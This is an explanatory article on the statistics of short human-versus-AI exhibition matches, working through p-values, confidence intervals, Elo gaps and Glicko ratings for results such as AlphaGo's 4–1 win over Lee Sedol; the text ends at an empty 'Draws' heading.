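# What a handful of exhibition games can show about capability gaps

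## Exhibition matches, ratings and the idea of a capability gap

An exhibition match is a short, publicised contest staged to show what a player or a system can do. Computer scientists have set programs against people in such matches for decades, first in chess and later in Go, poker and video games. Most of these matches last between two and twenty games. Readers often take the final score as a measure of how far ahead the winner is, and some use it to forecast what machines will do next.

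In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the Google subsidiary DeepMind, beat the South Korean professional Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one. Demis Hassabis (2016) called the result a milestone in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* and said it had arrived a decade before many people expected it. Science News reported in *Computer program bests world champion 4-1 in strategy game Go* that Go "has a new champion". Three years later OpenAI Five won both games of a match against OG, the reigning world champions of Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five attack each other's base. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the win demonstrated "superhuman performance on a difficult task". The survey *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) still cites the OG match as a sign of "superhuman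 capabilities", though it places the win at The International 2018, a tournament where, according to OpenAI (2019), the system lost.

AlphaGo won four games of five against one man, within a week, with two hours on each player's clock. OpenAI Five won both its games against one team, in a version of Dota 2 with 17 of the usual 117 playable characters. Most readers want to know the capability gap, which is the difference in underlying strength between two players under stated conditions. They cannot tell from a 2–0 score alone whether that gap is narrow or wide. A team that wins 60% of its games against some opponent will win both games of a two-game match 36% of the time, and a team that wins 95% of them will do so 90% of the time.

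### The matches

In August 2025 Google opened Kaggle Game Arena, a platform where AI models play one another. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* described the streamed chess knockout as "fun exhibition matches" and based the ranking on a separate schedule of over a hundred matches between every pair of models. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 in four straight games in the knockout's final, according to The Independent's *Elon Musk’s Grok loses to Sam Altman’s OpenAI in AI chess tournament* (2025). Both are general-purpose language models, so this is the only contest in the table below without a human player.

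Deep Blue was IBM's chess machine, and Garry Kasparov was the world champion when he played it. Claudico and Libratus, both from Carnegie Mellon University, played heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker in which players may bet any amount up to their whole stack of chips. AlphaStar is DeepMind's program for the strategy video game StarCraft II. Obscuro plays Fog of War chess, a variant in which players see only the squares their own pieces can reach. Ataraxos plays Stratego, a board wargame in which players cannot see the ranks of their opponent's pieces. The table gives scores from the named system's side, with a draw worth half a point.

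| System | Year | Game | Opponent | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | 1996 | Chess | Garry Kasparov | 6 | 2–4 |
| Deep Blue | 1997 | Chess | Garry Kasparov | 6 | 3½–2½ |
| Claudico | 2015 | Poker | Four professionals | 80,000 hands | −$732,713 in chips |
| AlphaGo | 2016 | Go | Lee Sedol | 5 | 4–1 |
| Libratus | 2017 | Poker | Four professionals | 120,000 hands | +$1,766,250 in chips |
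| AlphaStar | 2018 | StarCraft II | Dario "TLO" Wünsch | 5 | 5–0 |
| AlphaStar | 2018 | StarCraft II | Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz | 5 | 5–0 |
| AlphaStar (prototype) | 2019 | StarCraft II | Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz | 1 | 0–1 |
| OpenAI Five | 2019 | Dota 2 | OG | 2 | 2–0 |
| Obscuro | 2024 | Fog of War chess | Top-ranked player on chess.com | 20 | 16–4 |
| Ataraxos | by August 2025 | Stratego | Pim Niemeijer | 20 | 17–3 (15 wins, 4 draws) |
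| o3 | 2025 | Chess (Kaggle final) | Grok 4 | 4 | 4–0 |

The contests in these rows are less alike than the columns suggest. A poker hand is a much smaller unit of play than a game of Go, and much of it depends on the cards, so 80,000 hands do not provide 16,000 times as much evidence as five games. Not every contest was public, either. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) calls the two 5–0 wins test or benchmark matches and uses "exhibition match" only for the single game that MaNa won.

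### Four claims

People use results like these to support at least four claims, often without saying which one they mean:

1. The system can win a game against this opponent.
2. The system is stronger than this opponent.
3. The system is stronger than all humans.
4. The system is stronger by a given amount.

One game is enough to show that a system can win. The Computer History Museum's *Challenging the World Champion* records that Deep Blue's win in the opening game in 1996 was the first time a reigning world champion had lost to a computer in a tournament setting. Kasparov recovered to win the match, but that does not change the result of the first game. Likewise, Lee Sedol's win in the fourth game proves that a human could beat the AlphaGo of March 2016, regardless of the results of the other four.

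The stronger side is the one that would take more than half the points in the long run. Winning a short match suggests that a side is stronger but leaves room for doubt. Kasparov lost the 1997 rematch against Deep Blue, yet Schaeffer and Plaat, in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, thought he had played the better chess and failed to convert his chances. The people involved in the Claudico poker match disagreed about its result. Spice and Watts (2015), in the university's announcement, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest*, called it a "statistical tie" because the professionals' lead fell just short of significance. Bjorn Li, the professional who had won the most chips, concluded that "the humans remain on top for now". Li had a point, because a lead that narrowly misses significance is still weak evidence of superiority and is no evidence that the two sides are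 equal.

"Superhuman" usually means stronger than all humans, so applying the word to a system that has beaten a champion requires assuming it would also beat opponents it has not played. That would follow if strength were a single quantity, but Schaeffer and Plaat did not accept that it was. They wrote that Deep Blue had shown it could compete with Kasparov, but not that it could beat the other top grandmasters, and they suggested that Anatoly Karpov's positional style might give it trouble. Berner and colleagues express a similar reservation. Their abstract refers to superhuman performance, but the body of the paper says that one showmatch win "does not prove a broad understanding of the variety of challenges" that human players can present. OpenAI opened the system to the public five days after the match to test whether it could handle that variety.

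A claim about the size of a capability gap needs an estimate and some indication of its uncertainty. It is easy to slide from one kind of claim to another. Zhang and Sandholm (2025) report in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* that Obscuro scored 80% against the top-ranked player, convert this to a lead of 241 rating points, give a p-value of 0.0118 and conclude that Obscuro is superhuman. The p-value concerns only whether Obscuro is stronger than that one player. The 241 points are an estimate, given without a margin of error. The conclusion that Obscuro is superhuman rests mainly on the player's place at the top of the chess.com list, and partly on another 100 games in which Obscuro scored 97% against lower-rated opponents.

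Some people have drawn conclusions from these matches about AI's abilities beyond the game played. After the match in Seoul, Google wrote that the result "bodes well for AI's potential in solving other problems", but added that general intelligence was still a long way off. When Libratus won, its co-developer Tuomas Sandholm went further. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* quotes him as saying that the best AI had overtaken the best humans at strategic reasoning with imperfect information, a claim about a whole class of problems based on one card game.

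### From a score to a probability

Suppose a program wins eight of ten games against a champion and loses the other two. Statisticians have several easily confused ways to describe what follows from this result.

The *win probability* is the long-run share of games that one side would win against the other under fixed conditions. It can't be observed directly, so the 80% in the example is only an estimate. That estimate assumes that conditions stay the same and that one game does not influence the next, which is never quite true with human players. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, give a p-value for the Ataraxos series but warn that the games were far from independent, since Niemeijer could study the program between games and change his approach.

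A *confidence interval* is a range produced by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95%. One standard method checks every possible win probability and rules out those that fit the result badly. If the program's true win probability were below 44%, it would win eight or more games out of ten less than 2.5% of the time. If it were above 97%, it would win eight or fewer about as rarely. The remaining values run from 44% to 97%, so the champion could still be slightly the better player. The 95% describes how often the method captures the true value over many matches, not the probability that this particular interval contains it.

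The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the two sides were equal. Ten games between equals can unfold in 1,024 equally likely ways, of which 45 give the program exactly eight wins, 10 give it nine and one gives it ten. The one-sided p-value is therefore 56 in 1,024, or 5.5%. The two-sided p-value also counts the cases in which the champion wins eight or more, and is 10.9%. Researchers use both. Sokota and colleagues report a one-sided value, while the figure in Zhang and Sandholm's paper matches a two-sided test. Researchers customarily call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 5%.

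A small p-value does not imply a large gap, because even a small gap can be statistically significant over enough games. When Zhang and Sandholm played Obscuro against a copy of itself with one search technique switched off, the full version scored only 53.3%, but over 10,000 games that result was highly significant. The p-value is also not the probability that the two sides are equal. Calculating that probability requires specifying the alternative and how plausible it seemed before the games.

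The *likelihood ratio* compares a hypothesis with an alternative by dividing the probability of the observed result under the first by its probability under the second. A program with a 75% chance of winning each game wins exactly eight games out of ten 28.2% of the time, and a program equal to the champion does so 4.4% of the time. Eight wins therefore favour the first hypothesis by a factor of 6.4.

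How far that should move anyone depends on the *prior*, what they believed about the gap before the match. The *posterior* is what they should believe after it, and the rule that connects the two is short:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

An observer who thinks that only these two hypotheses are possible, and gives the 75% program a one-in-five chance, starts with odds of 1 to 4. The ten games raise those odds to 6.4 to 4, so the observer should now put the chance at 62%. Another observer, who began at even odds, should end at 86%. Both reasoned correctly from the same games, and they still disagree because they started with different odds.

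### Elo ratings

An *Elo rating* is a number for playing strength, on a scale where the difference between two ratings predicts the expected score. Expected score means average points per game, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw, so it equals the win probability only in games without draws. If D is a player's rating minus the opponent's, then

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

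When D is zero, the power of ten equals one and the formula gives one half. The expected scores of the two players always add up to one. For larger differences:

| Elo gap (D) | Expected score of the stronger player |
|---|---|
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

A player rated 400 points higher is expected to score ten points for every one the weaker player scores, and each further 400 rating points multiplies that ratio by ten. The expected score therefore rises more slowly as the gap widens. The first 100 rating points add 14 percentage points, and the step from 300 to 400 adds only six.

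The choice of curve is partly convention. According to Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, the United States Chess Federation first used a normal distribution, set so that a player with a 200-point lead had an expected score of 75%. It later switched to the logistic curve above, which gives slightly under 76%. Regan notes that players with such a lead actually score a little less than 75%, because the ratings are themselves uncertain.

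A chess rating averages a player's results against dozens of opponents over several years. Chess federations add up the player's expected scores against a series of opponents, compare the total with the points the player scored, and raise or lower the rating in proportion to the difference. On the scale of FIDE, the world chess federation, 2200 is roughly master level and the grandmaster title requires 2500. Kasparov was rated 2820 before the 1997 match, according to Schaeffer and Plaat, and today's programs are far above 3000.

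An *Elo gap* calculated from one match has no such history behind it. It comes from running the formula backwards, from a score to the D that would predict it. Obscuro's 16–4 result is a score of 80%, which gives its figure of 241 points. The imaginary ten-game match, at 8–2, is also 80% and gives the same gap, although its two-sided p-value is 0.11, compared with 0.012 for Obscuro's match.

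## What a score says about who is stronger

### Five games in Seoul

Lee Sedol had won 18 world titles before he played AlphaGo in a match that began on 9 March 2016, and he expected to win in a landslide. He resigned the first three games, which decided the match, but the organisers had announced that all five would be played whatever the score. In the fourth game, Lee found a strong reply at move 78. Google later put the chance of a human player thinking of it at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo responded with a mistake and lost. The fifth game stayed close for 280 moves, and Lee was about two and a half points behind when he resigned, according to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016).

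At the closing press conference Lee said, "I don't feel that AlphaGo is necessarily better than me". On the Computer-go mailing list, Simon reported that a colleague had asked whether the result was statistically significant and had suggested that Lee might have won 4–1 in another week. Simon believed AlphaGo was the better player and objected that a game of Go, with its hundreds of decisions, is nothing like a coin toss. His objection relies on what happened within the games. The score alone records only five outcomes, which are weaker evidence of who is stronger than most people assumed at the time.

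To see how much, we can treat the games as five independent trials in which AlphaGo has the same probability p of winning each game. We can ignore draws because the player who moved second received 7.5 points in compensation, and the half point rules out a tie.

### Three figures from one score

If the two players were equal, five games could turn out in 32 equally likely ways. AlphaGo wins all five games in one of these outcomes and exactly four in five others, so it would score 4–1 or better with probability 6/32, or about 19%. This is the one-sided p-value, and the two-sided p-value is 37.5%.

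Neither figure is close to the usual 5% threshold, which no score in a five-game match can meet on a two-sided test. If the players are evenly matched, each has a 1 in 32 chance of winning 5–0, so even a sweep has a p-value of 6.25%. AlphaStar's 5–0 wins over TLO and MaNa therefore each fall short. The shortest sweep that would be significant is 6–0.

The method used for the imaginary 8–2 match also gives the confidence interval here. At the low end, the limit is the win probability at which AlphaGo would score four or more wins only 2.5% of the time:

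5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 28%

At the high end, it is the win probability at which AlphaGo would win four or fewer only 2.5% of the time:

1 − p⁵ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 99.5%

The 95% interval runs from about 28% to 99.5%. Lee would be a clear favourite at the low end and would win one game in 200 at the high end.

For the posterior, the simplest starting point is a uniform prior, which treats every win probability from 0 to 100% as equally plausible before the match. A 4–1 score has a probability proportional to p⁴(1 − p), so after the match the plausibility of each p follows the curve 30p⁴(1 − p), where the 30 makes the total area equal to one. AlphaGo was the stronger player if p is above one half, and the area of the curve above that point is

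1 − (6/32 − 5/64) = 57/64 ≈ 89%

The figures of 19%, 28–99.5% and 89% do not conflict, because they measure different things. The 19% is how often an even player would do this well, and subtracting it from 100% does not give the probability that AlphaGo was stronger. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found this kind of mistake to be widespread even among people with advanced statistical training.

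The interval contains the win probabilities that the score does not sharply contradict, and it uses no prior. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, explain that a range with a 95% probability of containing the true value, called a credible interval, requires a further assumption about which values were plausible beforehand. With the uniform prior, the credible interval runs from 36% to 96%.

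Only the 89% addresses what most people wanted to know, and it depends on a uniform prior, which no game in Seoul could test. Few people who followed Go in early 2016 held anything close to that prior. A single game can also move the figure by several percentage points. If the match had stopped when it was decided, at 3–0, the same prior would have given 94%. Lee's win in the fourth game lowered that to 81%, and his loss in the fifth raised it to 89%.

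Under the uniform prior, the alternative week that Simon's colleague described was possible but unlikely. Averaged over the win probabilities that remain plausible after the match, Lee would have about a 7% chance of winning a new five-game match 4–1 or 5–0. If the players were equal, the chance would be 19%.

### When the games are not independent

Lee might also have played better in another week. If he was out of form the week of the match, that would have affected all five games, and playing more games that week would not have averaged out the effect.

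Parshakov (2026), in *What a Shorter Contest Really Costs*, measured this kind of dependence in professional Counter-Strike, a team shooting game in which the winners of one round can afford better weapons for the next. For N trials with correlation ρ between them,

effective trials = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Parshakov estimated a correlation of about 0.074, at which a half of 15 rounds carries as much information as 7.35 independent ones. The same correlation would reduce five games to 3.9. Go has no weapons to buy, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that a modest shared influence can remove about one game's worth of information from a short match.

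Learning during a match is a different problem because it changes the win probability from one game to the next. After the fourth game, a professional commentator quoted by Hassabis thought Lee could now read AlphaGo better. Software testers can avoid this problem. *CORE-RL* (2026), which describes a way to certify programs trained by trial and error, resets the simulator to a fresh random state before every trial so that nothing carries over. That was impossible with Lee, so the interval of 28% to 99.5% reflects only the luck of five independent games, and an interval that covered all the uncertainty would be somewhat wider.

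### Why five games need exact methods

Most introductory courses teach a quicker way to calculate an interval. Take the observed share of wins, s, and go up and down from it by

1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n)

where n is the number of games. The shortcut relies on the central limit theorem, according to which averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. Five observations are not many. For the 4–1 score the formula gives 80% plus or minus 35 points, a range from 45% to 115%, and no player wins 115% of games. After a clean sweep s(1 − s) is zero, so the interval has no width at all. On this formula, OpenAI Five's 2–0 win over OG would prove that it could never lose to them. The exact interval for 2–0 runs from 16% to 100%.

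A believable range that is too narrow is worse than an absurd one, because nothing alerts the reader to the error. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked how often the shortcut produces such ranges when researchers test language models on small sets of questions. They simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, for which they knew the true accuracy, and counted how often each kind of interval contained it. Even with 100 questions, the shortcut's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. With five games, the shortcut can do much worse. If a program's true win probability is 80%, the interval will contain that value in only 67% of matches, mainly because the program wins all five games in a third of them and the interval then collapses to a single point at 100%.

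The interval of 28% to 99.5% is a Clopper–Pearson interval, which is calculated from the exact probability of each possible score rather than a bell-curve approximation. As *CORE-RL* explains, it contains the true value at least as often as its confidence level states at every sample size, if the trials are independent. This guarantee makes the interval cautious, and Bowyer and colleagues consider it too wide in practice. They prefer either a credible interval from a uniform prior or the Wilson interval, an approximation that works well in small samples.

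| Method | 4–1 | 8–2 |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook shortcut | 45–115% | 55–105% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 28–99.5% | 44–97% |
| Wilson | 38–96% | 49–94% |

*LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a study of robots that learn tasks designed by a language model, ran ten trials of each task and printed the Wilson interval for every possible count of successes, including the 8–2 entry above. The endpoints given by the two sound methods differ by up to ten percentage points, but both methods' intervals include 50% for both scores. The shortcut's interval excludes 50% at 8–2, so relying on it would have meant reporting a significant result that the exact test does not support.

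Some statisticians would refuse to calculate anything from so few games. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, presents a software package for small AI evaluations that reports no statistics for fewer than 15 observations. Apart from the poker contests, only the two 20-game matches, Obscuro's and Ataraxos's, would meet that minimum. Arawjo notes that only 16% of more than 400 papers introducing AI benchmarks report any statistics. A minimum makes sense in a tool for people who may not know which method to choose, but an exact interval for five games is still valid, and its great width is useful because it shows how little the score establishes about who is stronger.

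### How many games it takes

A player who wins 60% of games against an opponent is clearly the better of the two, with a lead of about 70 Elo points. That player wins a best-of-five match only 68% of the time. The calculation adds up the ways of reaching three wins before the opponent does, with no losses, one loss or two:

0.6³ × (1 + 3 × 0.4 + 6 × 0.4²) = 0.683

A longer match makes the stronger player more likely to win, but the chance rises slowly. A player who wins 60% of single games wins a best-of-three 65% of the time, a best-of-seven 71% and a best-of-21 about 83%. Reaching 98% takes a best-of-101.

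In sports, too, the weaker team often wins. *How often does the best team win?* (Lopez, Matthews and Baumer, 2017) used a decade of betting odds to estimate the strength of every team in the four main North American leagues. For two randomly chosen teams on neutral ground, the better one had a median win probability of 67% in basketball and 56% in baseball. In a best-of-seven series, those probabilities rise to 83% and 63%. The paper calculates that baseball would need series of about 75 games for its playoffs to favour the better teams as reliably as basketball's do. *Are seven-game baseball playoffs fairer than five-game series* estimates that the two extra games would raise the better team's chance of winning by at most about 3.4 percentage points. *Randomness in Competitions* (2012) estimates that even over a 162-game season, baseball's strongest team finishes with the best record only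 31% of the time, though it has to finish ahead of 29 other teams, whereas AlphaGo had a single opponent.

Winning a match is easier than winning it by enough to rule out luck. To plan for the stricter standard, statisticians use *power*, the probability that a test will give a significant result if a gap of a stated size exists. They commonly aim for 80%.

For a true win rate of 60%, the number of games follows in three steps. If the players were equal, the observed share of wins over n games would vary around 50% with a standard error, or typical distance from the true value, of 0.5/√n. A two-sided 5% test calls a result significant when it lies 1.96 standard errors from 50%, which is a distance of 0.98/√n. To pass that mark 80% of the time, the true rate must lie beyond it by another 0.84 standard errors. At a 60% win rate the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4)/√n, so this adds 0.41/√n. The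 two distances must fit into the ten points between 50% and 60%:

(0.98 + 0.41)/√n = 0.10, which gives n ≈ 194

The last column of the table repeats the calculation for other win rates, with rounded results. The column before it gives the chance of a significant win in 20 games, which requires a score of at least 15–5.

| True win rate | Wins a best-of-five | Significant win over 20 games | Games needed |
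|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 59% | 6% | 780 |
| 60% | 68% | 13% | 190 |
| 75% | 90% | 62% | 30 |
| 90% | 99% | 99% | 10 |

This calculation also uses the bell curve, which is accurate enough in the upper rows. In the bottom row it gives a slightly low figure, as an exact count shows that 12 games are needed. Halving the distance from 50% roughly quadruples the number of games, so the figures rise steeply towards the top. An organiser can reduce the number somewhat by using a test designed to allow a check after every game. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) used such tests to compare two robot-control programs in simulation and needed 25% to 35% fewer trials. With a similar reduction, a 55% player would still need more than 500 games.

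A short match can reliably reveal only a large gap in strength. Twenty games will almost always show that a player who wins 90% of the time is stronger, but will nearly always fail to show this for one who wins 55%. The same statistics apply to AI safety testing, which needs much larger samples because the events it looks for are rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers two models, one of which gives unsafe answers to 1% of prompts and the other to 0.5%. Test suites of 250 to 2,100 prompts had only a 15% to 59% chance of detecting the difference, and an 80% chance would take about 3,700 prompts for each model.

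According to the same study, it is easier to bound one model's failure rate than to tell two models apart, and something similar is true of the match in Seoul. Five games were too few to distinguish AlphaGo from an equal, so the 4–1 score was only weak evidence that AlphaGo was better, but it was strong evidence against the landslide win that Lee and others had forecast for him. If AlphaGo had had a 10% chance of winning each game, it would have won four or more games in about one of every 2,200 such matches. With a 20% chance, it would have done so in about one of every 150.

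### "Not significant" does not mean "equal"

Lee's remark that AlphaGo was not necessarily better is a fair reading of the score, but the score doesn't show that the two were level. No match result could have made the test significant, so the lack of significance gives no information about whether there was a gap. The test would still have been non-significant if AlphaGo's true win probability had been 75% or 95%.

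Greenland and colleagues warn that in a small study even large effects may be "drowned in noise". They add that a non-significant result is compatible with many hypotheses besides no difference, and that one of the others usually fits the data better. An 80% chance of AlphaGo winning each game fits the 4–1 score best, and makes that exact score 2.6 times as probable as it would be if the players were equal. This is modest evidence that AlphaGo was stronger.

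Trained researchers usually misread non-significant findings. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, took 599 articles that mentioned a non-significant finding, from ten journals, and read their discussion sections. They estimate that 76% to 85% of such articles treat the finding as a sign that no effect exists, and that only 4% to 8% raise the possibility that the study missed a real one.

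Showing that two players are equal requires a different method. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, explains that an ordinary p-value can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no difference but not for it, and recommends equivalence tests among other methods. In an equivalence test, the investigator first decides what gap is too small to matter, then checks whether the data rule out anything larger. If a win probability between 45% and 55% counts as equal, a 95% confidence interval will fit inside that range only after nearly 400 games, and then only if the score is almost exactly level.

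## Turning a score into a rating gap, and how wide the error is

The Elo formula predicts a score from a rating gap. To go the other way, we take p as the share of points that one side scored and solve for D:

p = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

(1 − p)/p = 10^(−D/400)

D = 400 × log10(p/(1 − p))

The fraction p/(1 − p) is one side's points divided by the other's. For a 4–1 score it is 4, and the logarithm of 4 is 0.602, so the estimated gap is 241 rating points. Obscuro's 16–4 win at Fog of War chess has the same ratio, so it gives the same estimate.

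The luck in the score carries over into the estimate. Over n games without draws, the observed share of wins has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). To express this in rating points, we multiply it by the slope of the last formula, which is 174/(p(1 − p)), where 174 is 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10. The result is

standard error of D ≈ 174/√(n·p·(1 − p))

Rigaux and Kashima (2024) derive their error margins for chess programs this way in *Enhancing Chess Reinforcement Learning with Graph Representation*. For a 4–1 score the standard error is 174/√0.8, or about 194 points. A 16–4 score comes from four times as many games, so its standard error is half as large.

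This approximation relies on the bell curve, so with only a few games it is safer to convert each end of the exact interval into rating points.

| Score | Estimated gap | Standard error | Approximate 95% range | Exact 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–1 | +241 | 194 | −140 to +620 | −160 to +920 |
| 8–2 | +241 | 137 | −30 to +510 | −40 to +635 |
| 16–4 | +241 | 97 | +50 to +430 | +45 to +490 |

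The exact ranges extend much further above the estimate than below it, because each point on the scoreboard is worth more rating points as the score becomes more lopsided. In *Expert-Driven Genetic Algorithms for Simulating Evaluation Functions*, David, Koppel and Netanyahu (2017) matched two strong chess programs against one that judged positions by random criteria. One won 297–3, equivalent to a lead of 798 rating points, and the other won 296–4, equivalent to 748. That one-point difference over 300 games changed the lead by 50 rating points, but in an even match it would have changed it by only about two.

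For very lopsided scores, the estimated rating gap is also sensitive to the choice of curve. The conversion table in FIDE's rating regulations (2023) gives 240 points for a score of 80%, almost the same as the formula, but for 99% it gives 677 points where the formula gives 798.

Even when two players are about equal, measuring the rating gap precisely takes many games. The 95% margin is then roughly 680/√n points after n games, so it takes 46 games to get within 100 points, 185 to get within 50 and about 4,600 to get within 10. Zhang and Sandholm played 10,000 games to measure how much Obscuro gains when its thinking time rises from 8 to 16 seconds a move, and found a gain of 16 points, with a margin of about six.

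### Obscuro's three series

For the 20-game match, Zhang and Sandholm invited the player who topped chess.com's Fog of War list on 16 August 2024 with a rating of 2318. Each side had three minutes per game plus two seconds per move, the site's most popular time limit for Fog of War chess. The match was split into ten games on each of two days, which gave the player a night to analyse the first ten. Obscuro won 16–4 (p = 0.0118).

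The exact range runs from a 45-point lead, at which Obscuro would win 56% of games against this player, to a 490-point lead, at which it would win 94%. The range assumes a constant win probability, but the night of analysis may have changed it. If the player did find a weakness, the 80% score averages a stronger first day for Obscuro and a weaker second one.

Obscuro also played 117 games against people rated between 1450 and 2006. Zhang and Sandholm excluded 17 of these for reasons that included disconnections and opponents leaving early or clearly losing on purpose. An opponent who leaves or loses on purpose normally loses the point, so the exclusions probably did not inflate Obscuro's score. Obscuro won 97 of the remaining 100 games. The third opponent was the previous best Fog of War program, which Zhang and Sandholm had published in 2021.

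| Opponent | Games | Wins–draws–losses | Estimated gap | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked player | 20 | 16–0–4 | +241 | +45 to +490 |
| Players rated 1450 to 2006 | 100 | 97–0–3 | +604 | +410 to +880 |
| Previous best program | 1,000 | 834–33–133 | +302 | +275 to +335 |

The second series had five times as many games as the first, but its range is slightly wider because Obscuro lost only three games in it, compared with four in the first. Without draws, n(1 − p) is the number of games the stronger side lost, so the standard error equals 174/√(p × losses). When the stronger side wins nearly every game, p is close to 1 and the standard error depends almost entirely on the number of losses.

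### Shutouts

When the winner loses no games, the formula divides by zero and the best estimate of the gap is infinite. FIDE lists 800 points for a perfect score but calls the true figure "necessarily indeterminate". A small rule change can be enough to cause this. FIDE does not rate games played after one side has won a match, unless the organisers arrange otherwise in advance. Under the same rule in Go, AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol would count as 3–0, and the estimate would rise from 241 points to infinity.

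A shutout does provide a lower bound. We look for the win probability at which a clean sweep would happen only 5% of the time:

pⁿ = 0.05

For five games this gives p = 55%, and the Elo formula converts that to a lead of about 35 points.

| Score | Example | Lower bound on win probability | Lower bound on gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–0 | OpenAI Five against OG | 22% | −215 |
| 5–0 | AlphaStar against TLO, and again against MaNa | 55% | +35 |
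| 10–0 | AlphaStar's two matches combined | 74% | +185 |
| 60–0 | AlphaGo Master against Go professionals | 95% | +515 |

These are one-sided 95% bounds, which put the whole 5% risk of error at the low end because there is no upper limit to estimate. A 5–0 sweep therefore just excludes equality here, although a two-sided test would narrowly fail to exclude it. Despite its 2–0 win, OpenAI Five could have been up to 215 points weaker than OG.

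The 60–0 record dates from the turn of 2017, when an unknown account called Master began beating leading professionals on Asian Go servers. Scientific American reported that other players suspected it was a program. *Mysterious Tygem user Master(P) turns out to be AlphaGo* (Bambusch, 2017) lists South Korea's top player, Park Jungwhan, among those Master beat. On 4 January Hassabis revealed that Master was a new version of AlphaGo. *AlphaGo confirmed as Master/Magister* (American Go E-Journal, 2017) quotes him describing the contests as "unofficial online games at fast time controls".

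Sixty wins against many different people are much better evidence than a sweep against one person, who might have been playing badly that week. But the bound of 515 points applies to the average opponent and is weaker evidence about the strongest. Judging only by a 3–0 loss to Master, a player could have been up to 95 points stronger than Master in fast games.

Rating organisations need a number rather than a bound, and several get one by adding imaginary results. The English Chess Federation adds a dummy draw when it calculates a new player's rating, so that nobody has a perfect score. Rigaux and Kashima do the same for each pair of programs, which turns a sweep of n games into a lead of 400 × log10(2n + 1) points. For Master, the extra draw can be a real one. CGTN's *Who's next?* counted 61 games, including one drawn because of a network dropout. Including that game reduces the estimated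 gap from infinity to 833 points.

In *Performance rating in chess, tennis, and other contexts*, Ismail (2023) instead picks the rating at which the player would have had a 75% chance of a perfect score.

| Score | FIDE's table | One added draw | Ismail's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–0 | +800 | +280 | +324 |
| 5–0 | +800 | +417 | +491 |
| 10–0 | +800 | +529 | +614 |
| 60–0 | +800 | +833 | +927 |

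FIDE's figure ignores the length of the run. The other two methods account for it, but their results depend heavily on a threshold set by convention. If Ismail had chosen 50% instead of 75%, the estimate for a 5–0 score would fall from 491 to 331. A threshold of 5% would give the lower bounds in the previous table.

All of these calculations assume that nobody chose the games for their results. Ismail gives Bobby Fischer a performance rating of 3441 for winning 20 games in a row in 1970 and 1971. Even the 5% bound would put Fischer above 3000, although David and colleagues note that only four players had reached 2800 by 2009. The streak was the best stretch of a long career, so it overstates how well Fischer usually played.

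### Priors and Glicko

An imaginary draw acts as a prior, because it pulls an extreme score back towards equality and matters less as real games accumulate. FIDE adds two when it calculates a newcomer's first rating, both against hypothetical opponents rated 1800. Suppose a newcomer wins all five games against players who also average 1800. With the two draws, the score becomes six points out of seven, or 86%, and the first rating is 2109. Without them, the notional 800 points for a perfect score would have made it 2600.

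A prior can also distort results. Rigaux and Kashima found that their ratings were too low for the strongest players and too high for the weakest when compared with those from another program, BayesElo. They blame the prior's added draw, which in effect gives every weak player half a point against every strong one it meets.

Established players have no such prior, but a different convention used to reward them for perfect scores against weak opposition. FIDE treated any rating difference above 400 points as 400, for which the expected score is 92%. It multiplied the remaining 8% by 10 for top players, so each win was worth 0.8 points. ChessBase's *FIDE changes rating regulations* (2025) reports that Hikaru Nakamura, then second in the world, gained nine points by winning 11 games out of 11 against opponents rated no higher than 2250. Since October 2025 FIDE has used the actual difference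 for players rated 2650 or more.

In the mid-1990s, the statistician Mark Glickman developed Glicko, a rating system that tracks how uncertain each rating is. In *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition* (2000), Glickman writes that the "fundamental weakness" of Elo's system is that it treats all ratings as equally precise. Glicko gives each player a second number, the *ratings deviation* or RD, which works like a standard error. Players with a large RD typically see large changes in their ratings, as Glickman explains in *Glicko-Boost*. According to the help pages of FICS, a free online chess server, a player's true rating lies within two RDs of the published one with a probability of about 95%, and this range is a Bayesian interval, not a confidence interval.

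The usual starting values are a rating of 1500 and an RD of 350, so a newcomer's true rating could plausibly be anywhere from 800 to 2200. In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) started a chess-playing language model at these values and had it play 600 games against six levels of the chess program Stockfish.

The same starting values keep the estimate finite after a shutout. Suppose a newcomer wins 5–0 against an opponent whose true rating is known to be exactly 1500. Glickman's original formulas raise the newcomer's rating to about 1790 and reduce the RD to 142, for a range of roughly 1505 to 2075. The low end is close to the opponent's rating, much as in the exact calculation. The high end depends mostly on the prior, because five wins cannot rule out a much larger gap.

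### Draws

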